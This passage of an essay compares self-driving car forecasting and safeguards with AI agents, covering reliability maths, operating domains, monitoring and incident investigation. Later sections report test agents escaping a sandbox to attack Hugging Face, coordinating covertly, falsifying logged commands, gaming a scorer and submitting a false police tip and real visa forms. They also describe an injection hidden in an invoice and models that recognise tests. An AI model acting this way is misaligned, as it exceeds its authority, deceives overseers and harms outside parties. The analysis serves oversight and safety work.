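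But Brooks also predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo's passengers in San Francisco already choose both points, though the car sometimes stops a short walk away. Brooks still considers this forecast open. He argues that Waymo hasn't delivered what companies promised, because remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dark traffic signal and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open.

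He has a point about the promises. But he agreed to count services with remote staff when he scored his 50-city forecast. If he did the same here, he would be wrong by several years.

### From one failure in 1,000 miles to one in a million

A car that makes a serious mistake once in every 1,000 miles would complete a 20-mile demonstration without one 98 per cent of the time. A car that makes a serious mistake once in a million miles would do so almost every time, so a passenger on one trip couldn't tell the two cars apart. But a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would make 4,000 serious mistakes with the first car's software and four with the second's.

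Progress also looks nearly complete long before it is. If engineers start with one mistake per mile and reach one per 1,000 miles, they have removed 99.9 per cent of the mistakes but made only three of the six tenfold improvements needed to reach one per million miles. If each tenfold improvement takes two years, they have worked for six years and need another six.

Each tenfold improvement takes so much work partly because engineers have already fixed the common faults and have to find the rare ones one by one. They also see fewer mistakes to learn from. A test fleet of 100 cars that each drive 300 miles a day would make 30 mistakes a day at a rate of one per 1,000 miles, but only about one a month at one per million. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the cars had reached the first rate, the fleet would have to drive 3,000 miles without a mistake, which would take less than three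 hours, while showing that they had reached one per million would take 100 days without a mistake.

Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI work on Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, describes improving reliability as a "march of nines". In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that each extra nine, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, takes about the same work, and that his team got through perhaps two or three nines in five years. He also recalled a faultless ride in one of Google's cars around 2014, about six years before the public could ride in one without a safety driver.

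Karpathy's rule is an engineer's impression rather than a measured law, and more cars and better simulation could make a later nine take less work than an earlier one. Still, the rule helps explain how badly Uber misjudged its position in 2018. Waymo's cars drove 430 times as far between interventions as Uber's, a gap of more than two and a half nines. At Karpathy's pace at Tesla, closing that gap would have taken very roughly five years, and Uber had given itself less than a year.

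### How reliable are human drivers?

Alyssa Vance asked in *Humans are very reliable agents* (June 2022) why AI had advanced so quickly with images and text while self-driving cars seemed stuck. She answered that researchers usually judge a model by its average performance, but a driverless car has to fail catastrophically as rarely as people do.

Americans have about one road death per 100 million miles driven. Vance assumed that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, which gives one fatal error in 10 billion decisions. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked specifically on making a text model reliable and got it to fail about once in 33,000 attempts. That failure rate is about 300,000 times higher than the drivers' rate of fatal errors.

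Readers objected that very few of those 100 decisions are a matter of life and death. A driver who drifts out of a lane can steer back, and engineers design roads and cars so that small errors do little harm. The target is therefore less daunting than Vance's figure suggests. If a driver makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 decisions and corrects all but one in 100,000 of those errors, the result is still one fatal error in 10 billion decisions, but no single decision has to be nearly that reliable.

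The driver does have to notice the error, though, and some of Waymo's cars failed at exactly this in closed freeway lanes.

Vance expected AI to reach human reliability eventually, and Waymo's cars now have a better injury record than the average human driver on the surface streets where they drive. Her argument therefore explains the delay well, but it did not support the sceptics who concluded a few months later that driverless cars would never come.

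### Money, wishful thinking and vague promises

Many of the forecasters gained from being believed. Analysts valued Waymo at $175 billion in 2018, but a funding round before October 2022 implied a valuation of only $30 billion, according to a Bloomberg article quoted in *Proved Fucking Right!* (Atrios, 2022). Companies also controlled what outsiders saw. Rinehart describes a 2016 video in which a Tesla seemed to drive itself. An engineer later testified that he had helped to stage it with Musk's knowledge, and that the car had crashed.

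Forecasters faced few consequences for being wrong. In September 2024 a judge dismissed a lawsuit by Tesla investors over Musk's timelines after accepting that his statements were "corporate puffery".

But money can't be the whole explanation. Urmson had a company to promote in 2019 and was still right. George Hotz, who called the industry "a scam" in the Bloomberg article, sold a rival driver-assistance system, so at least one sceptic also had a commercial interest. In *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles* (2021), a contributor to the blog Crooked Timber explained why he had been too optimistic. Early trials in the desert had convinced him that the problem was nearly solved when engineers had solved only the easiest part. He also disliked driving and wanted the cars to arrive before he was 75.

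Brin knew in 2012 that work remained, but evidently not how much. At the same event, he said that Google was "dealing with a long list of eventualities", as *Google Is Known for Setting Ambitious Targets for Itself* reported.

Some forecasts would also have failed even with perfect software. Waymo had a working driverless service in October 2020, and six years later it had fewer than 4,500 cars. Lyft would have needed far more cars than that to provide most of its rides without drivers by 2021, as well as factories, depots and permits in dozens of cities. By 2022 Zimmer had reversed his view and expected drivers to keep their jobs for at least another decade, according to The Conversation.

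### Are AI forecasts making the same mistake?

Some AI forecasts are probably repeating the mistake made about driverless cars. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, succeeded half the time on software tasks of about an hour. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time only when tasks were about 15 minutes long.

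A simple model shows how much further the higher levels of reliability might be. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, and succeeds half the time on tasks of length *h*, then it succeeds with probability *p* on tasks of length

t = h × log₂(1/p)

If *h* is 60 minutes, the agent would complete 19-minute tasks 80 per cent of the time, which is close to METR's result. It would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about 52 seconds or less, and 99.9 per cent only on tasks of about five seconds or less.

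The delay this causes depends on how fast agents improve. Going from 52 seconds to an hour takes about six doublings. METR's 2025 paper estimated that task length had been doubling every seven months. At that rate, agents that complete hour-long tasks 50 per cent of the time would take about three and a half years to reach 99 per cent. If task length doubled every four months, they would take two years. The model is crude, because a good agent may notice and correct its own mistakes. But the gap exists for the same reason as in driving, and someone who has seen an agent succeed once is in much the same position as Karpathy was after his ride in 2014.

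Adoption can lag for similar reasons. A company that wants an agent to handle its invoices has to connect the agent to its accounts and decide who checks the payments and who is liable for a wrong one.

The comparison with driverless cars works badly for test scores, which have often risen faster than forecasters expected. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and successful forecasters how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put the chance at 8.6 per cent and the forecasters at 2.3 per cent. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. Forecasters recruited by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt in 2021 expected AI to solve about half of a well-known set of competition mathematics problems by 2025, and a Google model did so in 2022. A test score is an average, so a model can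 do very well on a test without the extra nines of reliability that a driverless car needs.

Software also spreads without factories or road permits. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

Many tasks also tolerate errors. Suppose a report takes a person an hour to write and ten minutes to check. If an AI system writes a good draft 80 per cent of the time, and a person rewrites the failures from scratch, the average report takes 22 minutes. Even at 50 per cent it takes 40 minutes, so the system is worth using at a level of reliability that would be unacceptable in a car. The benefit disappears if checking takes as long as writing, or if the checker misses a serious mistake.

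Vance estimated in her essay that a language model would have to avoid offensive remarks in all but one of 2.5 billion conversations to match McDonald's staff. Within months, companies released chatbots to the public without showing that they were anywhere near that reliable, and people used them anyway.

The driving record is therefore mainly relevant to forecasts that AI will do a whole job without supervision, where one mistake can do serious harm that is hard to undo. An article in Communications of the ACM makes this argument about medicine and humanoid robots, where rare cases can also injure people. For such jobs, a forecaster should ask how often the system fails, how often it can be allowed to fail, and how long the last tenfold improvement took. A good demonstration isn't enough to answer these questions. The sceptics' record matters equally, because a technology can eventually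 work even after missing its forecast dates for ten years.

Karpathy applied the lesson to AI as a whole in the 2025 interview. He put artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, at least a decade away and warned that companies were exaggerating what their agents could do, according to Fortune (2025). That seems too broad a lesson to draw from driving, because AGI would include many jobs in which people can easily check and correct the work. His forecast will also be hard to score in 2035 unless people first agree on what counts as AGI. Brooks complained in an early update to his own forecasts that the definition of a self-driving car "keeps changing", and AGI is much harder to define.

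## How does driving differ from the work of open-ended AI agents?

A robotaxi does one job on roads its operator has chosen, and people nearby usually notice when it fails. An open-ended AI agent may search the web, edit files and send money within an hour, and its mistakes can stay hidden for months. Companies can apply much of the robotaxi approach to an agent with a narrow job, such as paying invoices, but not yet to a general assistant, because nobody can list the situations it will meet or calculate how often it fails. Agents have some advantages over cars, mainly that a company can test them in copies of the systems they will work in and undo some of their mistakes.

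| Feature | Robotaxi | Open-ended agent | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | Driving, on chosen roads in stated conditions | Anything its tools allow | The company has to narrow the job before it can test it |
| Human benchmark and exposure | Human crash rates and miles driven | Usually neither | A list of incidents doesn't give a failure rate |
| Safe stop | Usually a stop at the kerb | Easy to pause, but work may be half finished | Each task needs its own rule for stopping and restarting |
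| Local, visible harm | One street, often with witnesses | Can spread through files and accounts unseen | Logs and checks have to replace witnesses |
| Identifiable owner | One company controls the car and its software | Several companies may share control | Contracts or laws have to name who is responsible |
| Keeps to its limits, tested or not | Can't change its own map or permissions | May find a way round a limit or recognise a test | Limits need to sit outside the agent, and checks must continue after release |
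| Copies and reversal | Nobody can undo an injury | Easy to copy; many actions are reversible | Companies can test more cheaply and delay risky actions |

### How narrow is the job?

A robotaxi's driving domain specifies the roads, weather and traffic it is designed for, and the car can act only by moving. Some AI agents are nearly as limited. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes domain-specific agents, which have a fixed range of tasks and only the tools they need, from general-purpose agents such as the programming agent Claude Code, which can edit files, run commands and use the internet.

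A list of permitted tools limits an agent only if each tool is narrow. A tool that looks up purchase orders does one thing. A command line is also a single entry on the list, but an agent can use it to do almost anything the computer account allows.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores a Waymo car and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model with tools, on scales from 0 to 5. Both got 4 for the complexity of their goals. The car scored higher for autonomy and for its effect on the world (4 against 3 on each), but lower for generality (2 against 3). These scores are judgments, and current agents would probably score higher than the 2024 model. Still, the scores suggest the car is easier to assess because its job is narrower, even though it acts more independently.

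### What would count as an agent's mile?

Researchers can compare Waymo with human drivers because they know roughly how far both have driven. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) suggests measuring an agent's exposure, meaning its opportunities to fail, in task-hours or tool calls, but notes that such records are rare.

The choice of unit can change the measured error rate. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 invoices with ten tool calls each and gets five wrong, which is one error per 2,000 calls. After an update, it uses 20 calls per invoice and still gets five wrong. Its error rate per call has halved, but the company is no better off. Errors per invoice would be a more useful measure.

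Public lists of failures can't fill this gap. A rising count can reflect more reporting, more use or more harm per use, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects publicly disclosed failures and warns against using its totals to estimate how common failures are, partly because people seldom report a safeguard that worked.

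Comparing incident rates can mislead even when exposure is counted. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles for autonomous cars, against about 2.1 police-reported crashes for human drivers. But the autonomous-car incidents included near misses and came from several jurisdictions, while the miles came only from California. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) want evaluators to specify in advance the outcomes, exposure and conditions they are comparing. A company could do this for an agent that handles invoices by counting wrong payments per 1,000 similar invoices, for both the agent and its own accounts staff. A general assistant has no obvious human counterpart, since no single employee does the same mix of work.

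### Is pausing an agent like parking a car?

A robotaxi can respond to many different faults by pulling over. A paused AI agent won't block an ambulance, as a stopped robotaxi can, but it may leave a task half done. For example, an invoice agent might stop after sending a payment but before recording it. When it restarts, it may find the invoice marked unpaid and pay it again. The company therefore needs a rule that makes the agent check the bank's records before it resumes, and other tasks need different rules.

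Pausing can also harm people who depend on the work. If an agent that runs payroll stops on payday, the staff don't get paid.

### Who notices a failure, and who is responsible?

Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Each part seems to have worked, so the mistake may not show until the machine breaks.

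An agent can also spread its mistakes further than a car can. One car endangers the people around it, but an agent with access to shared files could alter thousands of records in minutes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) finds that safety-critical industries set limits on the worst outcomes as well as average performance. American aviation, for example, aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The harm an agent can do at worst depends largely on which accounts and files it can reach, so the company deploying it can reduce that harm by withholding access.

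Waymo owns its cars, develops their driving software and runs the remote assistance, so a regulator knows whom to contact. With an agent, one company may train the model, another may build the product and a third may give that product access to its bank account. If the first company updates the model, the third company's test results may no longer apply, even though that company has changed nothing. A contract can settle which of them pays for a mistake, but an outsider who receives a harmful email may not know that an agent sent it or whose agent it was.

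### Will an agent respect its limits?

When Waymo removes freeways from its routing software, the car cannot put them back, but an agent that can write code may find another way to finish its task when a limit blocks the obvious one. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity tests in which agents got past the barriers meant to contain them, although the testers had weakened or switched off some of the usual safeguards.

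An agent might also influence the people who supervise it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) ask in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* how developers could stop an agent with the wrong goals from gradually persuading inattentive users to approve risky actions. A Waymo can send a remote assistant a badly worded question, but it has no goal of gaining more freedom.

Test results are also harder to trust if an agent can recognise a test. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised emissions tests and cut its diesel cars' pollution only during them. A language model might notice that an invoice comes from an invented supplier without anyone programming it to do so. If it were more careful with such invoices, even 3,000 perfect tests would be weak evidence about its real work. The company would also need to check a random sample of real payments, without giving the agent any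 sign of which ones.

### Where agents are easier

A company can test its agent by giving a copy of it last year's invoices, with payments switched off, and comparing the results with what staff paid. This is better than a driving simulation in one respect, because engineers have to model how a simulated cyclist would react to the car, while an old invoice stays the same whatever the agent does. But the test can't show how a supplier would answer the agent's emails, and the staff's decisions may include mistakes.

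Many of an agent's actions can also be reversed. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup or cancel a payment scheduled for tomorrow, though it can't take back a confidential email that someone has read. Delaying an agent's actions makes mistakes much easier to catch. A safety driver often has one to three seconds to prevent a crash, while a company that holds every payment for 24 hours, which few suppliers would mind, gives its accountant a day to find a mistake.

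### Cummings's five conclusions

Missy Cummings drew five conclusions about AI from her time as a safety adviser at NHTSA, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*:

- **Programmers' errors replace operators' errors.** A fault in the code can stay hidden until the right conditions arise.
- **Failures are hard to predict.** Cars from several makers have braked hard for no obvious reason.
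- **Estimating probabilities isn't the same as judgment.** In June 2022 a Cruise car stopped halfway through a left turn because it wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn. The other car hit it.
- **Maintenance matters as much as development.** In March 2023 a Cruise car hit an articulated bus after its software estimated the position of the bus's rear from the size of an ordinary bus and rejected correct lidar data.
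- **AI affects the system around it.** About 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to remote staff and caused a traffic jam.

*Deploying AI*, a set of slides by Cummings, applies the same lessons to "any kind of algorithmic decision maker". The conclusion about maintenance applies best to agents. A supplier can change the layout of its invoices just as a city can buy longer buses, and Waymo's school-bus fault shows that an update can cause failures too. The conclusion about systems also applies. If many companies use the same model and it wrongly treats one supplier's invoices as fraudulent, that supplier could lose most of its income in a week.

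Her conclusion about judgment now looks too strong. She wrote in 2023 that language models "simply cannot cope with a lack of information" and that driverless cars had the same weakness. Judging by Waymo's injury record since then, statistical prediction can handle a lot of uncertainty within a domain. She also contrasted cars, which can kill, with language models, which may produce nonsense. That distinction matters less once a model can use tools.

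Cummings wants government agencies to set operating boundaries for AI systems and issue permits. This would require officials with enough technical knowledge, which she says governments lack, and boundaries that someone can write down.

### Can AI in general have an operational design domain?

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes writing such boundaries for AI by adapting the operational design domain from driving. She argues that nobody can assess a general model for every possible use, just as aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general. Assessors would therefore pick one application, such as health or finance, and look for hazards by combining four other categories: the people involved, the parts of the system where harm could start, protected characteristics such as race or disability,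 and assets such as money and data.

This could reveal hazards that a test of average accuracy would miss, such as a skin-cancer classifier that works badly on darker skin. But the lists contain roughly eight kinds of people, six parts of the system, 19 characteristics and seven assets, which makes more than 6,000 combinations for a single application. Assessors would have to skip most of them, and could skip some that matter. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate how likely each hazard is. Her categories help people think about risk, but software can't enforce most of them the way it can keep a car off a freeway.

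*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) focuses on enforcement. It argues that an agent needs three separate checks because the information for each becomes available at a different time. The user layer checks the plan against the request and the rules before the agent looks at its surroundings. The operational layer checks whether current conditions are inside the domain. It also sets how independently the agent may act, which tools it may use and how long it may continue before a checkpoint. The functional layer monitors the actions themselves. If conditions become unsuitable, the agent loses some freedom, hands over to a person or enters a minimal risk condition.

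In one example, a care robot visits three residents' rooms. The operational layer cancels one visit because a clinical procedure is taking place in that room. The functional layer stops the robot when someone steps into the corridor.

If the layers work with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the chance that all three work is at least

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2

Three layers that each work 99 per cent of the time therefore guarantee only 97 per cent reliability overall. To guarantee less than one failure in 10,000 runs by this rule, each layer must fail less than about once in 30,000. To show that for one layer with 95 per cent confidence, a company would need about 90,000 runs without a failure. Testing the whole agent directly against the one-in-10,000 target would take only about 30,000. Separate layers help the company find out which check failed, but they don't reduce the number of test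 runs needed unless it also measures how often the layers fail together.

These numbers also depend on the assumption that each run is independent of the others. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's steps depend on earlier ones, and that several layers built on one language model may fail at once. The functional layer suits a robot better than an office agent because its main methods limit things like speed and force.

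### Borrowing the levels of driving automation

Several writers have created levels for agents similar to SAE's for cars, but the same number can mean different things. A level 3 agent needs a person's input for critical decisions on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, while on the scale in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) it works alone in some conditions and may ask a person to take over. Conffab's *The 5 levels of AI agent autonomy* (2025) describes another scale, for programming agents, on which level 0 is the time before AI.

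Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their scale directly from SAE's, but changed an important part of Level 4. SAE requires a Level 4 car to reach a safe stop by itself, whereas their level 4 agent works alone in certain circumstances and relies on human oversight outside them. An agent could therefore qualify for level 4 on their scale without being able to stop safely on its own.

Feng and colleagues define their levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat autonomy as a design choice, since a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step. An independent body would test the agent and certify its highest permitted level, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or surroundings. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for companies to rate their own agents,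 uses these levels.

The approver is the weak point, because they may start clicking "yes" without reading. The people who searched luggage images missed a much larger share of the tools when tools were rare, and an accountant who sees one bad invoice in 100 could have the same problem. The levels also don't measure how much damage an agent can do, so an agent that only does sums and one that pays suppliers could both run unattended at the same level.

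### A domain for an invoice agent

Suppose a company wants an agent to pay its routine invoices. It could write the following domain.

| Condition | Inside the domain | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Payments from one company account to suppliers whose bank details staff have checked | The payment software refuses |
| Amounts | Up to $2,000 an invoice and $20,000 a day | An accountant decides |
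| Tools | Reading invoices, looking up purchase orders, scheduling payments | The agent has no outgoing email, browser or command line |
| Hours | 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on working days, with a named accountant on duty | Invoices wait |
| Documents | Invoices in dollars that match a purchase order | An accountant decides |

The company should build the limits on accounts and amounts into the payment software. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a written instruction to a model isn't an enforceable limit. Pan and colleagues recommend describing the agent's job as carefully as a junior employee's, but giving the agent no more access than an untrusted program. With the limits in the software, the agent can lose at most $20,000 a day, or $100,000 if nobody checks the account for a working week.

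The agent could still make serious mistakes without leaving the domain:

- A delivery arrives broken, and the warehouse tells the buyer by phone. The invoice matches the purchase order, so the agent pays it.
- The government imposes sanctions on a supplier overnight, and the agent makes a payment that was legal the day before.
- A dishonest supplier sends ten false invoices of $1,900 against an open purchase order. Each is below the limit, and so is the total.
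- An invoice contains hidden text that tells the agent to reject a competitor's invoices. The agent obeys, and the payment limits don't help because no money leaves the account.
- At the end of the year, 400 unusual invoices arrive at once. If each takes three minutes, the accountant has 20 hours of work, and suppliers wait for their money.

The company can add a rule for each of these cases, but only after someone has thought of the case. Nothing in the agent's records shows that the invoice for the broken delivery is different, just as no cones marked the closure during the police traffic break on Interstate 280.

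A second agent could check the first one's work, but Pan and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model tend to fail together. If each misses one false invoice in 100 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 10,000. But if the checker misses half of the false invoices the first agent missed, both will miss one in 200.

The limits on accounts and amounts work regardless of what the agent concludes, as the ban on freeways does for Waymo's cars, but a rule against paying disputed invoices works only if the agent learns about the dispute. The domain therefore can't prevent every wrong payment, but it can cap the losses at an amount the company has chosen.

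Such limits are much harder to set for a general assistant. Suppose a company gives one agent 50 tasks, each with sensible limits. One task requires access to salary records and another requires outgoing email, so the agent can send the salaries to an outsider. The company would have to check 1,225 pairs of tasks for problems like this, and then groups of three. It could avoid the problem by giving each task to a separate agent with its own permissions, but it would then have 50 narrow agents instead of an open-ended one.

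## How have safeguards like those for robotaxis worked with AI agents?

AI developers now use versions of the main robotaxi safeguards. The most basic one, keeping a system within set limits, failed repeatedly in 2026. Agents being tested reached outside websites and company networks, and their developers often took weeks or months to notice. Holding back releases worked better when companies chose to do it. Outside researchers examined the worst incident, but on terms agreed with OpenAI, the company responsible, and OpenAI could redact their report.

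### A limit that depended on the agents

Waymo keeps its cars off freeways by removing freeways from their routes. OpenAI tried to confine its agents by running some tests without internet access in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code.

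According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents could fetch software from an internal server that was connected to the internet. They exploited security flaws in the server to get online and leave one another messages. Unlike Waymo's limit, the sandbox left a route to the internet open and relied on the agents being unable to use it.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

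The agents also had nothing like a robotaxi's safe stop, and they rarely gave up on a task that looked impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken.

Some of OpenAI's agents recognised that they had left their task, whereas the Waymos had failed to recognise a closed lane. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". Another paused, then treated a different agent's "GO" message, which set a six-minute deadline, as permission to continue. Unlike the remote employee whose wrong answer sent a Waymo past a school bus, the agent that posted "GO" had no authority to answer. Other agents refused to take part in the attack, which is encouraging, but a barrier that works on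 all agents is still needed.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out sample tasks on random web pages. On a Philadelphia police page, the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying anything or entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), a hostile blog post that draws on statements from Anthropic and the police.

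In another test, a model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reported that Anthropic considers these incidents less serious than earlier ones and their real effects minimal. That is a fair description of the harm, but the safeguards that worked came from outside the company. A police spam filter stopped the tip, and the State Department processed none of the applications. Outside intervention was also what worked when police blocked a Waymo on Interstate 280. Anthropic has since restricted some of its models' internet access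 during testing, which is a stronger limit than a longer list of forbidden actions.

### Release in stages, but testing with fewer safeguards

Waymo puts a specialist on board its newest cars as an extra safeguard. OpenAI did the opposite with its most experimental model, which was for internal research only and ran with reduced safeguards compared with its public products. That model led the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test.

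OpenAI reduced the safeguards because the test was meant to show what the models could do and what protection they would need. But a test without the usual controls needs stronger containment and closer monitoring. OpenAI already used software to monitor models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in this test. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That claim may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for the later review using what it had learned from the attack.

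OpenAI's public releases were more cautious. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cybersecurity capabilities. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is how a staged rollout should work, with a bad test result stopping the next step. But OpenAI set the standard and judged the result itself, much as Waymo's Safety Board does.

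As with robotaxis, restricting customers' access doesn't protect everyone else. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Companies can also use powerful models heavily before any release. Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These estimates are good evidence that staff are using the model, though self-reports are weak evidence of productivity.

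OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, can use tools during training or testing. For Astra-class models, the rule covers every use with tools. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Stopping by default is a sound rule. Half an hour would have been fast enough for the July attack, which developed over several days, but a faster attack could be over before the 30 minutes were up.

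### What would a safety case have caught?

Waymo prepares a safety case before it releases new driving software. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. Asking for one that early makes sense because the Hugging Face attack came mainly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

A safety case for the July test would have needed at least the four claims below. The dates and safeguards come from OpenAI's account.

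| Claim | Safeguard | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can't reach the internet | A sandbox that OpenAI had tested | An agent got online on 26 May |
| Agents can't contact one another | No communication tools in most tests | An agent left a note for others on 12 May |
| Staff will notice a breakout in time | Monitors on many training runs | No such monitor on this test; the alert came on 19 July, eight days after the breach |
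| Agents stop when a task is impossible | None mentioned | Agents kept trying tasks that no OpenAI model had solved |

The first two claims were already false about six weeks before the test. An internal team had noticed both problems in late May, but the leaders who responded to a server outage in early July didn't understand the significance of those problems. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the agents' messages. It then resumed testing, and the agents were online again by 8 July.

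Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI largely agrees and concedes that some of them should have led to an earlier response. A written safety case would have helped only if the team that saw the signs had told the people writing it, but it would at least have given someone a reason to ask whether agents had escaped before.

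Anthropic already publishes a document similar to a safety case, called a Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed the section on models acting against their developer's intentions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. Reviewers who see only the finished document can find gaps in its argument, but they can't easily tell whether the evidence is accurate or complete.

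METR got much more access for an 11-week study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It saw internal data and interviewed staff. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a regulator could examine it in private.

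### Who investigated the Hugging Face attack?

After a serious robotaxi crash, the NTSB can investigate without the operator's consent. No American agency has that role for AI. Instead, OpenAI agreed to let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate the attack. They published a joint report on 26 August, about six weeks after it.

They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The company first gave them about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning. When they reported that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. This access improved the findings.

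The limits were serious too. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warning signs in May and the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's network. The agreement covered seven questions about what the agents did and why. It excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes, the same subjects the NTSB examined in the Uber case.

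The two accounts also differ on motive. OpenAI describes agents looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Most agents already had the answer, according to OpenAI, but believed the scorer would reject it if they hadn't found it in the intended way. They attacked another company to get round this check, which OpenAI's scorer didn't actually have. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better wouldn't have been enough to prevent the attack.

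The evidence was harder to trust than a car's crash data. After the Santa Monica collision, for example, the NTSB could compare the car's video with the school's. Here, agents had falsified some of the commands they appeared to run in about 7 per cent of the records, though the investigators found only small, obvious trials of the technique. The three investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they warned that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception by it.

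The investigators took no fee, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, mostly to do the work itself. Their need for companies to keep inviting them was a bigger threat to their independence. They acknowledged that fear of losing future invitations had affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

Two commentators quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, want a federal body modelled on the NTSB, with the power to compel documents and testimony, so that investigators would not need an invitation. Its first answers need not take a year. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of root causes could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The NTSB already publishes a preliminary account before it determines the cause.

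### How long did the companies take to tell anyone?

The table shows how many days after each incident the developer told the affected organisation. The Medicare dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which used documents released to Australia's parliament. The Philadelphia dates come from Freedom Bunker, and the visa notification comes from Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026).

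| Incident in 2026 | Developer found it | Developer told those affected | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11 July | 20 July | By 21 July | About 10 days |
| Medicare portal, 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 83 days |
| Philadelphia police, 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 81 days |
| Visa forms, May and August | Not reported | 8 October | Over four months for the first |

Hugging Face itself had found the attack. It disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

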